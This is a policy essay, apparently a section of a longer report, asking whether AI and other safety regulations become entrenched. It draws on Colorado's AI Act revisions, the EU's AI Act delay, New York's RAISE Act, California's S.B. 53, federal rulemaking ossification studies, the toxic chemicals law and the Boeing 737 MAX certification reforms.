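Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Some technology companies had asked him to reject it. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that he felt comfortable with it because its duties would not begin until 2026, which left "ample time" for improvements. A week after the signing, business groups complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that most of their concerns remained unaddressed.

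The law was less than a month old when Governor Polis, the attorney general and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. Their joint letter for the State of Colorado (2024) proposed a narrower definition of AI, less disclosure in advance and more investigation after the fact. They also said they were open to a delay.

Agreeing on the details was much harder. An attempt to amend the law failed in the 2025 regular session, as did a late attempt to postpone it. Polis put the subject on the agenda of a special session that August, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. The Colorado Sun (2025) describes a deal between legislators, consumer advocates and the technology industry that seemed close on Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez then cut everything from his bill except a delay of the law's start date from 1 February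 to 30 June 2026.

The delay passed the Senate by 29 to 3 and the House by 48 to 14. All but two of the opposing votes came from Democrats, some of whom thought the legislature was giving in to technology companies. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original law, withdrew her name from the bill and accused the companies of refusing any liability. Business and education groups welcomed the extra months, although Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025) found them frustrated that their wider complaints remained unresolved.

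Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. As the group was finishing, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to stop the original law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April 2026 a federal court approved an agreement that the attorney general would hold off enforcing the law while xAI sought an injunction, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*.

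Legislators introduced the replacement, S.B. 26-189, four days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). After two years of argument, Polis signed the bill on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the original duties entirely. Developers must tell their business customers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its limitations are. A company that uses the system to help make a decision about someone must notify that person beforehand. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. It must also let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider. These duties begin on 1 January 2027.

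Colorado's new law drops the general duty of care, the risk management programme, the yearly impact assessment and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) nevertheless warns companies that some of the new duties may be harder to carry out because they apply to individual decisions. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that many likely users of such systems are exempt and that individuals cannot sue.

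The current form of Colorado's law is still not quite settled. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules in late November 2026, which gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, so companies may have a legal duty in January before anyone can enforce it.

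The new law resembles the leaders' letter of June 2024 in narrowing definitions and relying on the attorney general. But it leaves substantial duties on businesses that use AI, whereas the leaders had wanted to concentrate on developers. Colorado took 23 months to make changes whose general direction its leaders had announced almost immediately. They had learned what companies expected the law to cost, but nobody could learn whether it reduced discrimination, because the original law never took effect.

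### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Similar duties for AI built into regulated products were due a year later. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before the first deadline. It delayed the first set of duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

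In July 2025, more than forty European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause. But lawmakers also had a practical reason to delay, because the technical standards were late and without them companies would have had to guess what counted as compliance. This makes the EU's delay a better example of correction than Colorado's first delay, though lawmakers had learned only that preparations were behind schedule and had no evidence yet about how the duties worked.

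The Omnibus also made the AI Act stricter in one respect. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of frontier developers, which had applied since August 2025.

### New York's agreement before the signature

New York amended its law fastest, but the 98 days overstate how quickly its legislature can reconsider a law, because Governor Kathy Hochul had already negotiated the changes when she signed the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection, in a memorandum, that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she made her signature conditional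 on the legislature agreeing to amend the Act in 2026.

Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January and Hochul signed it on 27 March. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published on 2 January, analysed the future amended version because the original text she had just signed was already obsolete. The amendment looks more like the last stage of enacting the law than a correction of it.

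The signed text had covered developers according to the cost of the computing they used for training. The amendment replaced that with California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue and lowered the penalties. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, calls the result "narrower and less punitive" than the version the legislature passed in June 2025. CSIS notes that the bill also lost provisions from an earlier version, which would have covered some cheap models made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and forbidden developers to deploy models that posed too high a risk.

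Some changes made the law stricter. The amendment added loss of control over AI to the risks that developers must consider, and New York lowered the number of deaths that makes an incident catastrophic from 100 to 50. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. Depending on how far that power extends, New York may be able to use it to update details that California could change only by passing a new act.

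### From S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, so California had no law to amend. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, introduced S.B. 53 a hundred days later, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. California corrected a failed proposal, which is easier than changing a law because nobody has to give up an existing rule.

The new law dropped S.B. 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, along with its duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. It also gave developers longer than the earlier bill's 72 hours to report incidents. These changes addressed the industry's complaint that S.B. 1047 was too burdensome.

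The drafters did much less about one of Newsom's objections. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. An early version of S.B. 53 partly addressed this by requiring the attorney general to propose a remedy to the legislature if he found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The drafters removed that clause, kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and added the revenue test, which excludes still more developers.

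CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had crossed the threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret. Still, California found a version that could pass within a year without closing the gap the governor had described.

### Illinois adds an audit

Later states can also add to the template. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's S.B. 315 in July 2026. As National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* explains, the law requires certain large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, as California does, and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. California and New York had both considered mandatory outside evaluation and dropped it.

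CSIS suggests that the narrow final version of S.B. 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because New York's law and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. This is evidence of imitation, which doesn't by itself make a rule hard to abandon. A legislator who wants to pass a bill has good reason to copy one that has already survived industry lobbying and a governor's review. Illinois departed from that version without obvious difficulty.

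But Illinois kept the framework and added the audit to it. An auditor can usefully check whether a developer follows its framework, but this doesn't help much if the framework measures the wrong thing. CSIS also worries that the law's duties and penalties for evaluators could discourage small independent research groups from doing the work. If so, a few large audit firms might get most of the business and have a strong interest in keeping the requirement as it is.

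### Changes made before anyone had to comply

The sceptics' best evidence would be an amendment based on experience of a law in force, but none of these cases provides one. Colorado, New York and the EU changed duties that had not yet taken effect, so there were no old filings to redo and no established auditors to object.

Some companies had prepared early for Colorado's original law, which offered a defence to those that followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO 42001, and also found and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker reports that this defence shaped many compliance budgets. The legislature abolished it anyway. This is only mild evidence against the idea that early spending protects a rule, because a company that has spent money preparing for a strict law will usually still be glad to escape it. The fear of lock-in depends more on auditors and consultants whose income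 comes from the rule, and they had hardly had time to establish themselves.

The start dates also helped to force decisions. Colorado's legislature replaced its law with 47 days left, and the EU acted with six days left. If Colorado's legislators had done nothing, the original duties would have applied on 30 June, subject to the agreement on enforcement, so businesses needed a new bill and consumer advocates could ask for something in return. Once a law is in force, it stays in force if legislators do nothing, and its critics have no comparable deadline to get the other side to negotiate.

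Legislatures have occasionally changed AI duties after they took effect. In 2025, for example, Utah narrowed a duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, about a year after the duty began. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* lists Utah among the states with pioneering AI laws and says some of these states have since narrowed their laws, while others have expanded or blocked them. But Utah's rule concerned honesty towards customers and required little investment.

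None of the legislatures in these cases has redesigned a frontier safety duty after it took effect, but they have had little opportunity. The EU's duties are about 16 months old and California's about 11, while New York's begin in January 2027 and Illinois's audits in January 2028. The lack of a redesign so far is therefore weak evidence about whether one would be difficult.

### Loosening and tightening

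In August 2025, Colorado's legislators could not agree on how to improve the state's AI law, but within two days they voted by a large majority to postpone it. Redesigning it took another 259 days. Legislators who disagree about what duties the law should impose can still vote for a delay, because a delay leaves that question open.

The votes on the two versions of Colorado's law also suggest that lighter duties are easier to pass. The original won 65% of the votes cast in the House, and its replacement won 90%. Part of the difference may come from two years of negotiation and the lawsuit, since a supporter of strict rules might have accepted the replacement rather than risk losing everything in court. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, James Coleman, a sponsor of the replacement,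 defended it as the product of years of work and reasonable for businesses to follow.

One general reason to expect this pattern is that the companies a rule covers know what it will cost them and can afford to send people to every hearing. The people who might benefit from a stricter rule are far more numerous, but most don't know they would benefit. For frontier AI, the benefit may be avoiding a disaster, which makes it even harder to organise people in support of the rule.

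Legislatures can overcome this, as the Illinois audits and the EU's prohibition show. Colorado's method is neater because it makes the law stricter automatically. The state's attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, but that requirement expires on 1 January 2030, and companies will need a new bill to keep it. A frontier safety law could do the same, for instance by exempting smaller developers only until a fixed date.

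Another state may also tighten the rules. The largest developers sell their models across the country, so Illinois can require audits that California chose not to require of the same companies, without either state amending an existing law. This works only while states are free to set their own rules, and the federal government has been trying to limit that freedom.

The record is more reassuring to people who fear that early laws will be too strict than to those who fear they will be too weak. Legislatures have lightened or postponed duties before they took effect, but none covered here has yet strengthened a frontier safety duty that developers were already obeying.

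### Coming back every session

Sceptics also argue that no single vote is final, because the same legislatures return to AI every session. Colorado considered its AI Act in 2024, twice in 2025 and again in 2026, when it also passed a separate law on chatbot safety. Wiener needed only one more session to get a frontier bill signed. CSIS counts hundreds of state AI bills in the past few years. Legislators may therefore reconsider a mistake in an American state law within a year, whereas the EU's general reports on its AI Act are four years apart.

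This is a real advantage that makes permanent lock-in less likely, but a bill can get a hearing and still fail. In the same session that they replaced the AI Act, Colorado's legislators let other technology bills die, including one to restrict government access to location data from number-plate cameras, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. Rewriting the AI Act also took several sessions even though the governor, the attorney general and the sponsor all wanted changes from the start.

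Regular sessions work best for correcting rules that someone has a strong reason to attack. Colorado's impact assessments would have cost money, so companies kept asking for their removal. But when S.B. 53 leaves out a small but dangerous model, no company loses money and the model's developer would rather not raise the subject, so someone else has to bring the gap to the legislature and persuade it to act. California's 2027 session, which follows the Department of Technology's first recommendations, will be an early test of whether legislators will update a frontier safety law without the pressure of an approaching start date.

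## Do US federal rules harden once they are written?

A legislature can also leave the details of a law to an agency, which can change a number without needing a legislative majority each time. New York may have done this with its new office for frontier AI, and the European Commission has this kind of power over the EU's compute threshold. Whether delegation keeps rules current depends on how easily agencies can revise them. US federal agencies have a long record of making and revising rules, in fields from car safety to chemicals.

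### Making a rule and repealing one

Congress often passes a statute that sets an aim and tells an agency to fill in the details. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and then publishes a final rule with an explanation. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important drafts before they are published, and a rule with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year needs a cost-benefit analysis. Companies or campaigners who object to the final rule can ask a federal court to strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious".

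Judges made that last step harder in the 1970s. As Yackee and Yackee (2012) explain in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, courts began to require detailed reasons, serious attention to alternatives and a strong justification for any departure from past decisions, which lawyers call "hard look" review. In 1959 the National Park Service could finish a rule by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words about the comments on a rule for signs and structures in one Washington park, and another 6,000 on the rule's history and justification.

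An agency has to take the same steps to repeal a rule, because the Act defines rulemaking to include amendment and repeal. In 1981, under the Reagan administration, the highway safety agency revoked a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later, the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons. *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013) quotes a 2008 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, who complained that the courts had made rulemaking "laborious" and "seemingly never-ending", whether an agency was adding rules or removing them. By contrast, a president can revoke an executive order with a signature.

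### The ossification thesis

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it. Donald Elliott, a former chief lawyer of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had used the metaphor of ossification, the hardening of tissue into bone, at a conference in 1990. Yackee and Yackee list four harms that McGarity attributed to ossification: agencies fail to regulate, take too long, abandon their proposals, or use less proper methods.

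McGarity praised the original procedure to a Senate committee for letting affected people submit information and challenge the result, but he objects to what courts, presidents and Congress added to it. By his account, the Federal Trade Commission usually needed one or two years in the 1960s to get from a proposal to a final rule, while an average rule might later take five. Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, wrote in 1995 that an agency will seldom attempt a rule that will take five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours and that a court is as likely as not to reject.

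The thesis is mostly about rules that agencies fail to make, but it would also explain why outdated rules survive. An official who notices that a threshold no longer works can spend years amending it or take the easier option of leaving it alone.

### From rules to recalls

The best-known evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which Congress set up in 1966 to make manufacturers build safer cars. The agency had about 50 standards in place by 1976, but it lost three major court cases in 1972, including one that Chrysler brought over automatic restraints. The court accepted most of that rule but sent it back because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummies precisely enough.

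Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who studied the agency in the 1980s, argued that such defeats led officials to avoid writing rules. Officials turned instead to recalls of defective cars, which judges treated more favorably. The agency had lost six of twelve cases over its rules but only one over a recall. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

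Coglianese disputes that the agency retreated. Its safety rules grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002, while federal regulations as a whole only doubled in length. The standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car in 1968–1978 and $760 in 1991–2001, in constant dollars. The recall totals also included many recalls that manufacturers started themselves. Coglianese thinks that falling public support, changing budgets and the normal life cycle of a new programme explain the trends better than court defeats do.

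His figures are good evidence that the agency kept adding rules, but weaker evidence that it could revise existing ones, because a rulebook also gets longer when an agency adds new requirements and leaves the old ones in place.

The later history partly reconciles the two accounts. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) reports that the agency returned to rulemaking around 2000, largely because Congress ordered it to. Its new rules mostly required every manufacturer to fit equipment that many already fitted, such as electronic stability control, so manufacturers had little reason to sue. But the agency was now following the industry's priorities and timetable, and Mashaw and Harfst think the long delay over airbags shows that this approach may have led to deaths.

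An agency trying to avoid lawsuits can publish plenty of rules and still require only what companies have already chosen to do. Anyone who fears a weak template for AI should find this more worrying than a slowdown in rulemaking. S.B. 53 is similar, though its drafters were trying to avoid a veto rather than a lawsuit.

### Counting the rules

Case studies can't show whether the highway agency was typical, but *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) covers every active federal agency that wrote rules between 1983 and 2006. It compares proposals subject to extra procedures, such as White House review, with those that were not. The extra procedures did not significantly delay rules and may have sped them up, although this effect faded or reversed for proposals that had long been pending.

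Those data begin after the courts had become stricter, so they don't cover rulemaking before ossification was supposed to have set in. For the 2012 study, the Yackees collected every proposal on which the Department of the Interior invited comments from 1950 to 1990. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout the period and dealt with varied subjects, including endangered species, mining and national parks. They found 2,792 separate proposals and 2,718 final rules, and divided them at the end of 1975.

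| Interior Department rules | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Final within a year of the proposal | 90% | 65% |

The last two rows exclude proposals that the department withdrew. Volume rose and the success rate hardly changed, which contradicts two predictions of the thesis. Delay did increase, with the time needed to finish 90% of the rules doubling from one year to two. Yackee and Yackee reply that two years isn't long by McGarity's own standards, and that only 17 rules took five years or more. They also suggest that some of the extra time was well spent, because the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014 and gave the public a fuller explanation.

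They also cite evidence that court defeats hamper agencies less than the thesis implies. William Jordan followed 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the federal appeals court in Washington sent rules back to an agency. In all but five, the agency still achieved at least part of its original aim, often by explaining itself better.

The rise in volume is less impressive when broken down by agency. The Fish and Wildlife Service went from 16 final rules a year to 44, mainly because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it a long list of plants and animals to consider. The rest of the Interior Department increased its output by only about 9%. The department could evidently carry out a new instruction from Congress, but correcting an old rule is a different task.

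### What the counts leave out

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had tested the wrong claim. Agencies make thousands of rules a year, most of them uncontroversial, and he agrees that they can do so quickly. He believes ossification affects the roughly one hundred rules a year that have a large economic impact. He admits that he and others often described the thesis too broadly.

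The Yackees also counted only the time after a rule was proposed. An agency may work on a rule for years before proposing it, because a court can reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposal. Pierce cites a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, which took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. He applies that ratio to the Yackees' results and concludes that most of Interior's rules took six to eight years in all. There is little reason to expect the same ratio at Interior, because limits on toxic emissions need far more technical preparation than most rules about parks and grazing.

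Pierce's narrower claim is more persuasive, but there is little evidence for it either. He concedes that nobody has measured the time and staff needed for a large sample of major rules, and that most studies look at only one or a few. To decide how long is too long, he proposes relying on the judgement of people who know the agencies well. They may be right, but many of them have believed the thesis for years.

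No count can include rules that an agency never attempted. If officials propose only what they expect to survive, 88% of proposals can succeed even if officials have dropped many good ideas. The Yackees acknowledge this and try to estimate the demand for rules from mentions of each agency in Congress and from opinion polls. The polls don't suggest that the public wanted much more regulation after 1975 than before, but general views about government are weak evidence of whether a particular mining rule needed updating.

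The research therefore suggests that agencies can issue routine rules within a year or two of proposing them. Contested technical rules can take much longer, though nobody knows how much longer in general.

### Do agencies go back to old rules?

*Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* cites a finding by Wagner and colleagues that agencies revise their rules much more often than Congress revises statutes. Wagner's earlier study suggests that petitions and lawsuits are one reason, because they led the EPA to keep changing its air pollution rules for years after issuing them. Companies that can afford lawyers can therefore get a rule reopened, usually to fix something that is costing them money.

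Retrospective review is supposed to catch the other problems. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review, within ten years, any rule with a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities. President Clinton's 1993 executive order required agencies to review their significant rules periodically. In 2011, President Obama ordered each agency to draw up a plan to find rules that were outmoded, ineffective or too burdensome.

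The results depend heavily on who chooses which rules to review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined more than 1,300 reviews by nine agencies from 2001 to 2006. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), it found that reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do more often led to action. A second audit, in 2014, covered 246 reviews that 22 agencies had completed under Obama's order. More than 90% led the agency to revise, clarify or remove some text.

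That figure is weaker evidence against ossification than it seems, because an agency that picks its own rules for review will naturally pick some that it already means to change. A change made to "clarify" a rule may also be very minor. Agencies had estimated cost savings for only 38 of the 246 reviews. The required reviews are a better test of whether a schedule alone can get an old rule changed, and they seldom led to changes.

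In *Moving Forward with Regulatory Lookback* (2013), Coglianese judged that retrospective review was still ad hoc and largely unmanaged, despite decades of presidential orders. Joseph Aldy, an economist, reached a related conclusion in a 2014 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Agencies rarely decide, when they write a rule, what data they will need to find out whether it worked, so by the time of the review it is hard to tell what would have happened without the rule. Aldy recommended planning the evaluation at the start.

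California's yearly review of the definitions in S.B. 53 resembles the required kind of review. It has a date and a list of topics, but no one has to collect evidence about developers the law misses.

### The deregulatory orders

President Trump has gone further than asking for reviews. In January 2025 he ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. In April 2025 he told them to repeal rules they considered clearly unlawful, without first inviting public comment. He directed them to use an exception in the Administrative Procedure Act that lets an agency skip that step when it has "good cause". Courts have usually read the exception narrowly, so an agency that relies on it risks having the repeal struck down.

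The EPA used the ordinary procedure for its largest repeal. In July 2025 it proposed to withdraw the legal basis for its climate rules on vehicles, a 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. It took comments and issued the final repeal in February 2026, about six and a half months after the proposal. Opponents promptly sued.

Six and a half months is fast for such a contested rule, which is evidence against any strong claim that federal rules are fixed in place. The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* observes that complaints about procedure usually come from supporters of regulation. But a determined administration can get through the same procedure whether it wants to regulate or deregulate, at least until a court rules. *A Race for the Regs* found a similar pattern in the calmer period from 1997 to 2014, when agencies finished federal rules faster if one party controlled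 both Congress and the presidency, and faster still if a statute set a deadline.

Political will is a poor substitute for learning which rules work, though. A quota of ten repeals for every new rule encourages officials to look for rules that are easy to remove, whether or not those rules still work, and gives them no reason to replace a weak rule with a better one.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

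A statute can also keep an agency from correcting a known problem. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals. Manufacturers had to notify the agency before they made a new chemical, but the roughly 62,000 already in commerce could stay there without review unless the EPA showed that one posed an unreasonable risk. This gave companies a reason to keep using old chemicals, because a safer new one would face review.

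In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer and lung disease. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a risk. The court took this to mean that the EPA had to examine less drastic options and show they would not be enough before it could impose a ban. It also faulted the agency for paying too little attention to the dangers of substitutes.

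Few chemicals had as much evidence against them as asbestos, so the ruling suggested that the EPA could ban hardly any chemicals. Before the 2016 reform, the EPA had used this part of the Act to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

The Government Accountability Office was recommending changes to the Act by 1994, but Congress didn't make them until 2016. The reform passed the House by 403 votes to 12 and became law that June. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement, required the EPA to judge whether a chemical is dangerous without considering cost, and set deadlines for reviewing chemicals already on the market. Chemical companies supported it, partly because states had begun to write their own rules and the reform limited what states could do. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still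 imported, with long phase-outs for some of them.

This case comes close to the strong evidence of harmful lock-in that the cases from AI law lack. Reformers could identify the bad clause and a better replacement, yet the original stayed in force for 25 years after a court had shown what it did. Why it stayed is less clear. Companies had built products and factories around the exempted chemicals, so switching would have been costly, but they also had lobbyists, and Congress had other priorities. Some of the delay was ordinary opposition, which can protect a bad clause even when replacing it would cost little.

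The Act shows how a weak law can be harder to fix than a strict one. Companies would have asked Congress every year for relief from a strict chemicals law. The people harmed by asbestos were scattered, and many fell ill decades after breathing it in. Companies joined the push for reform once state laws threatened to cost them more than reform would.

### How far this applies to AI laws

The ossification thesis applies only loosely to the new frontier AI laws, because most of them leave little for an agency to write. S.B. 53, for example, sets out the duties itself, and developers fill in the details. Federal procedure also doesn't govern state agencies, which have their own versions of notice, comment and review. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) found little sign that these procedures have stopped rulemaking. They surveyed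 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states, whose answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules quickly. Agency leaders may overstate their own performance, but the result is mildly encouraging for New York if its new office has broad power to make rules.

Disclosure duties should also be easier to revise than a ban. An agency could change what a framework must describe without proving that a particular model is dangerous, and developers would have less money at stake in a lawsuit. The EPA lost its asbestos case because it bore the burden of proof for a drastic measure. A state would face the same difficulty under an AI law that required it to show that no milder measure would work before ordering a model off the market.

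The exemption for existing products matters less for AI. A chemical can stay in use for a century, while developers replace their leading models within a year or so. An exemption for existing models would soon cover only obsolete ones, unless developers could keep it by calling each new model an update.

Speed is a more serious problem for AI than for most of the fields in these studies. The Yackees consider a year from proposal to final rule a respectable pace, which is reasonable for a rule about grazing. Anthropic has revised its policy every 128 days on average, a rate of nearly three versions a year. Even an agency with no ossification would struggle to keep a technical threshold current through ordinary rulemaking.

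The history of the chemicals law is most relevant to people who think the present frameworks require too little, because companies have no reason to push for a missing requirement. The 2016 reform gave the EPA deadlines for deciding whether particular chemicals were dangerous. A state could likewise require an official to decide by a set date whether capability thresholds still work, and to publish the evidence for the decision.

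## Do accidents force open entrenched safety rules?

Asbestos harms people slowly, so no single disaster exposed the weakness of the chemicals law. Sceptics can argue that AI would be different, and that a bad safety rule would last only until the first serious accident. On this view, a sudden disaster caused by a model would put legislators under pressure to act within weeks, and auditors and compliance departments would struggle to defend a template that had just failed in public.

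### Policy windows and focusing events

The theory behind this argument comes mainly from two political scientists, John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) summarises his theory that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely independently. Policy can change when someone promoting a solution attaches it to a problem while the political mood is favourable. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and a disaster can open one.

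Birkland studies disasters, which he calls focusing events. They are rare and harmful, affect a particular place or community, and become known to the public and officials at the same time. The people responsible therefore have little chance to agree on a quiet response first. In *After Disaster*, he compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

Birkland now considers his early version of the theory too mechanical. It assumed that a disaster draws attention to its causes, so people learn from it and fix the policy that failed. But a disaster also attracts people who already have proposals to promote. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after them.

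People may also disagree about whether anything failed. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, and the nuclear industry told Congress that its backup systems had worked. Birkland cites research showing that nuclear power had lost its political protection by 1974, five years before the accident that many people think ended the construction of new reactors in the United States.

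The theory therefore supports only a modest version of the sceptical claim. Birkland writes that a focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not guarantee a change in policy. A bad template is most likely to be replaced after a disaster if somebody has already worked out a better one and is ready to promote it.

### How often does a redesign follow?

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often accidents force open entrenched safety rules. The largest comparison is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by the historian Edward Balleisen and three colleagues. It contains ten case studies of offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan, along with essays on psychology, economics and politics.

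The editors wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, so they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed. The book therefore can't show how often crises lead to change. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say that some crises produce no significant reform, and suggest American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples. They add that important reforms can happen without a crisis, as when Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990.

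When governments do respond, they have many options. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), a presentation about the project, mentions replacing officials, requiring more disclosure, tightening standards, raising penalties and reorganising agencies. Most of these leave the basic design of a rule unchanged. Another presentation, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), suggests that significant reform is more likely if the harm is severe, has clear victims and villains, and seems close to home. Reform is also more likely if the government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked. Balleisen adds that the process often takes a decade or more.

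*Regulatory Breakdown* (2012), a collection of essays edited by Cary Coglianese, puts more emphasis on the danger of reforming too quickly. In its first chapter, Coglianese and Christopher Carrigan argue that politicians often respond before they know the facts and use the occasion to pass measures they already wanted. They also point out that a disaster doesn't prove that regulation failed. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* explains their argument that a country that wants oil has to accept some chance of a spill, since only a ban would remove the risk. An AI accident could likewise happen under a good framework, and legislators who responded by replacing it would be discarding rules that worked about as well as any could.

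### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes come close to the sceptics' ideal case. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The crashes discredited a well-established way of regulating. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its work certifying aircraft, an arrangement called delegation. Congress had encouraged more delegation for years, and did so again in a law President Trump signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

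The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had done so. US airlines could fly it again from November 2020, once Boeing had changed the software to compare readings from two sensors.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month, as part of a large spending bill. Under the Act, the FAA must approve the individual employees who do certification work for it. The agency may not delegate certain decisions about critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose more about safety-critical systems and run formal programmes for managing safety risks. The FAA finished the rule for those programmes in April 2024, five years after the second crash.

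Congress made delegation stricter but did not end it. Keeping delegation isn't necessarily lock-in, because the FAA would need many more engineers to do all the work itself, and new government inspectors might not know the aircraft as well as Boeing's staff do. Under the remediability test, calling it lock-in would require showing that the gain in safety outweighed these drawbacks.

Another part of the Act looks more like lock-in. After a two-year grace period, it barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then. It argued that pilots who moved between versions would be safer with the same cockpit in all of them. In December 2022 Congress exempted the two versions but required extra safety equipment across the MAX fleet. Boeing's argument was reasonable, but this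 is also how an old standard survives, because each aircraft already flying with the old cockpit was a reason to build the next one the same way.

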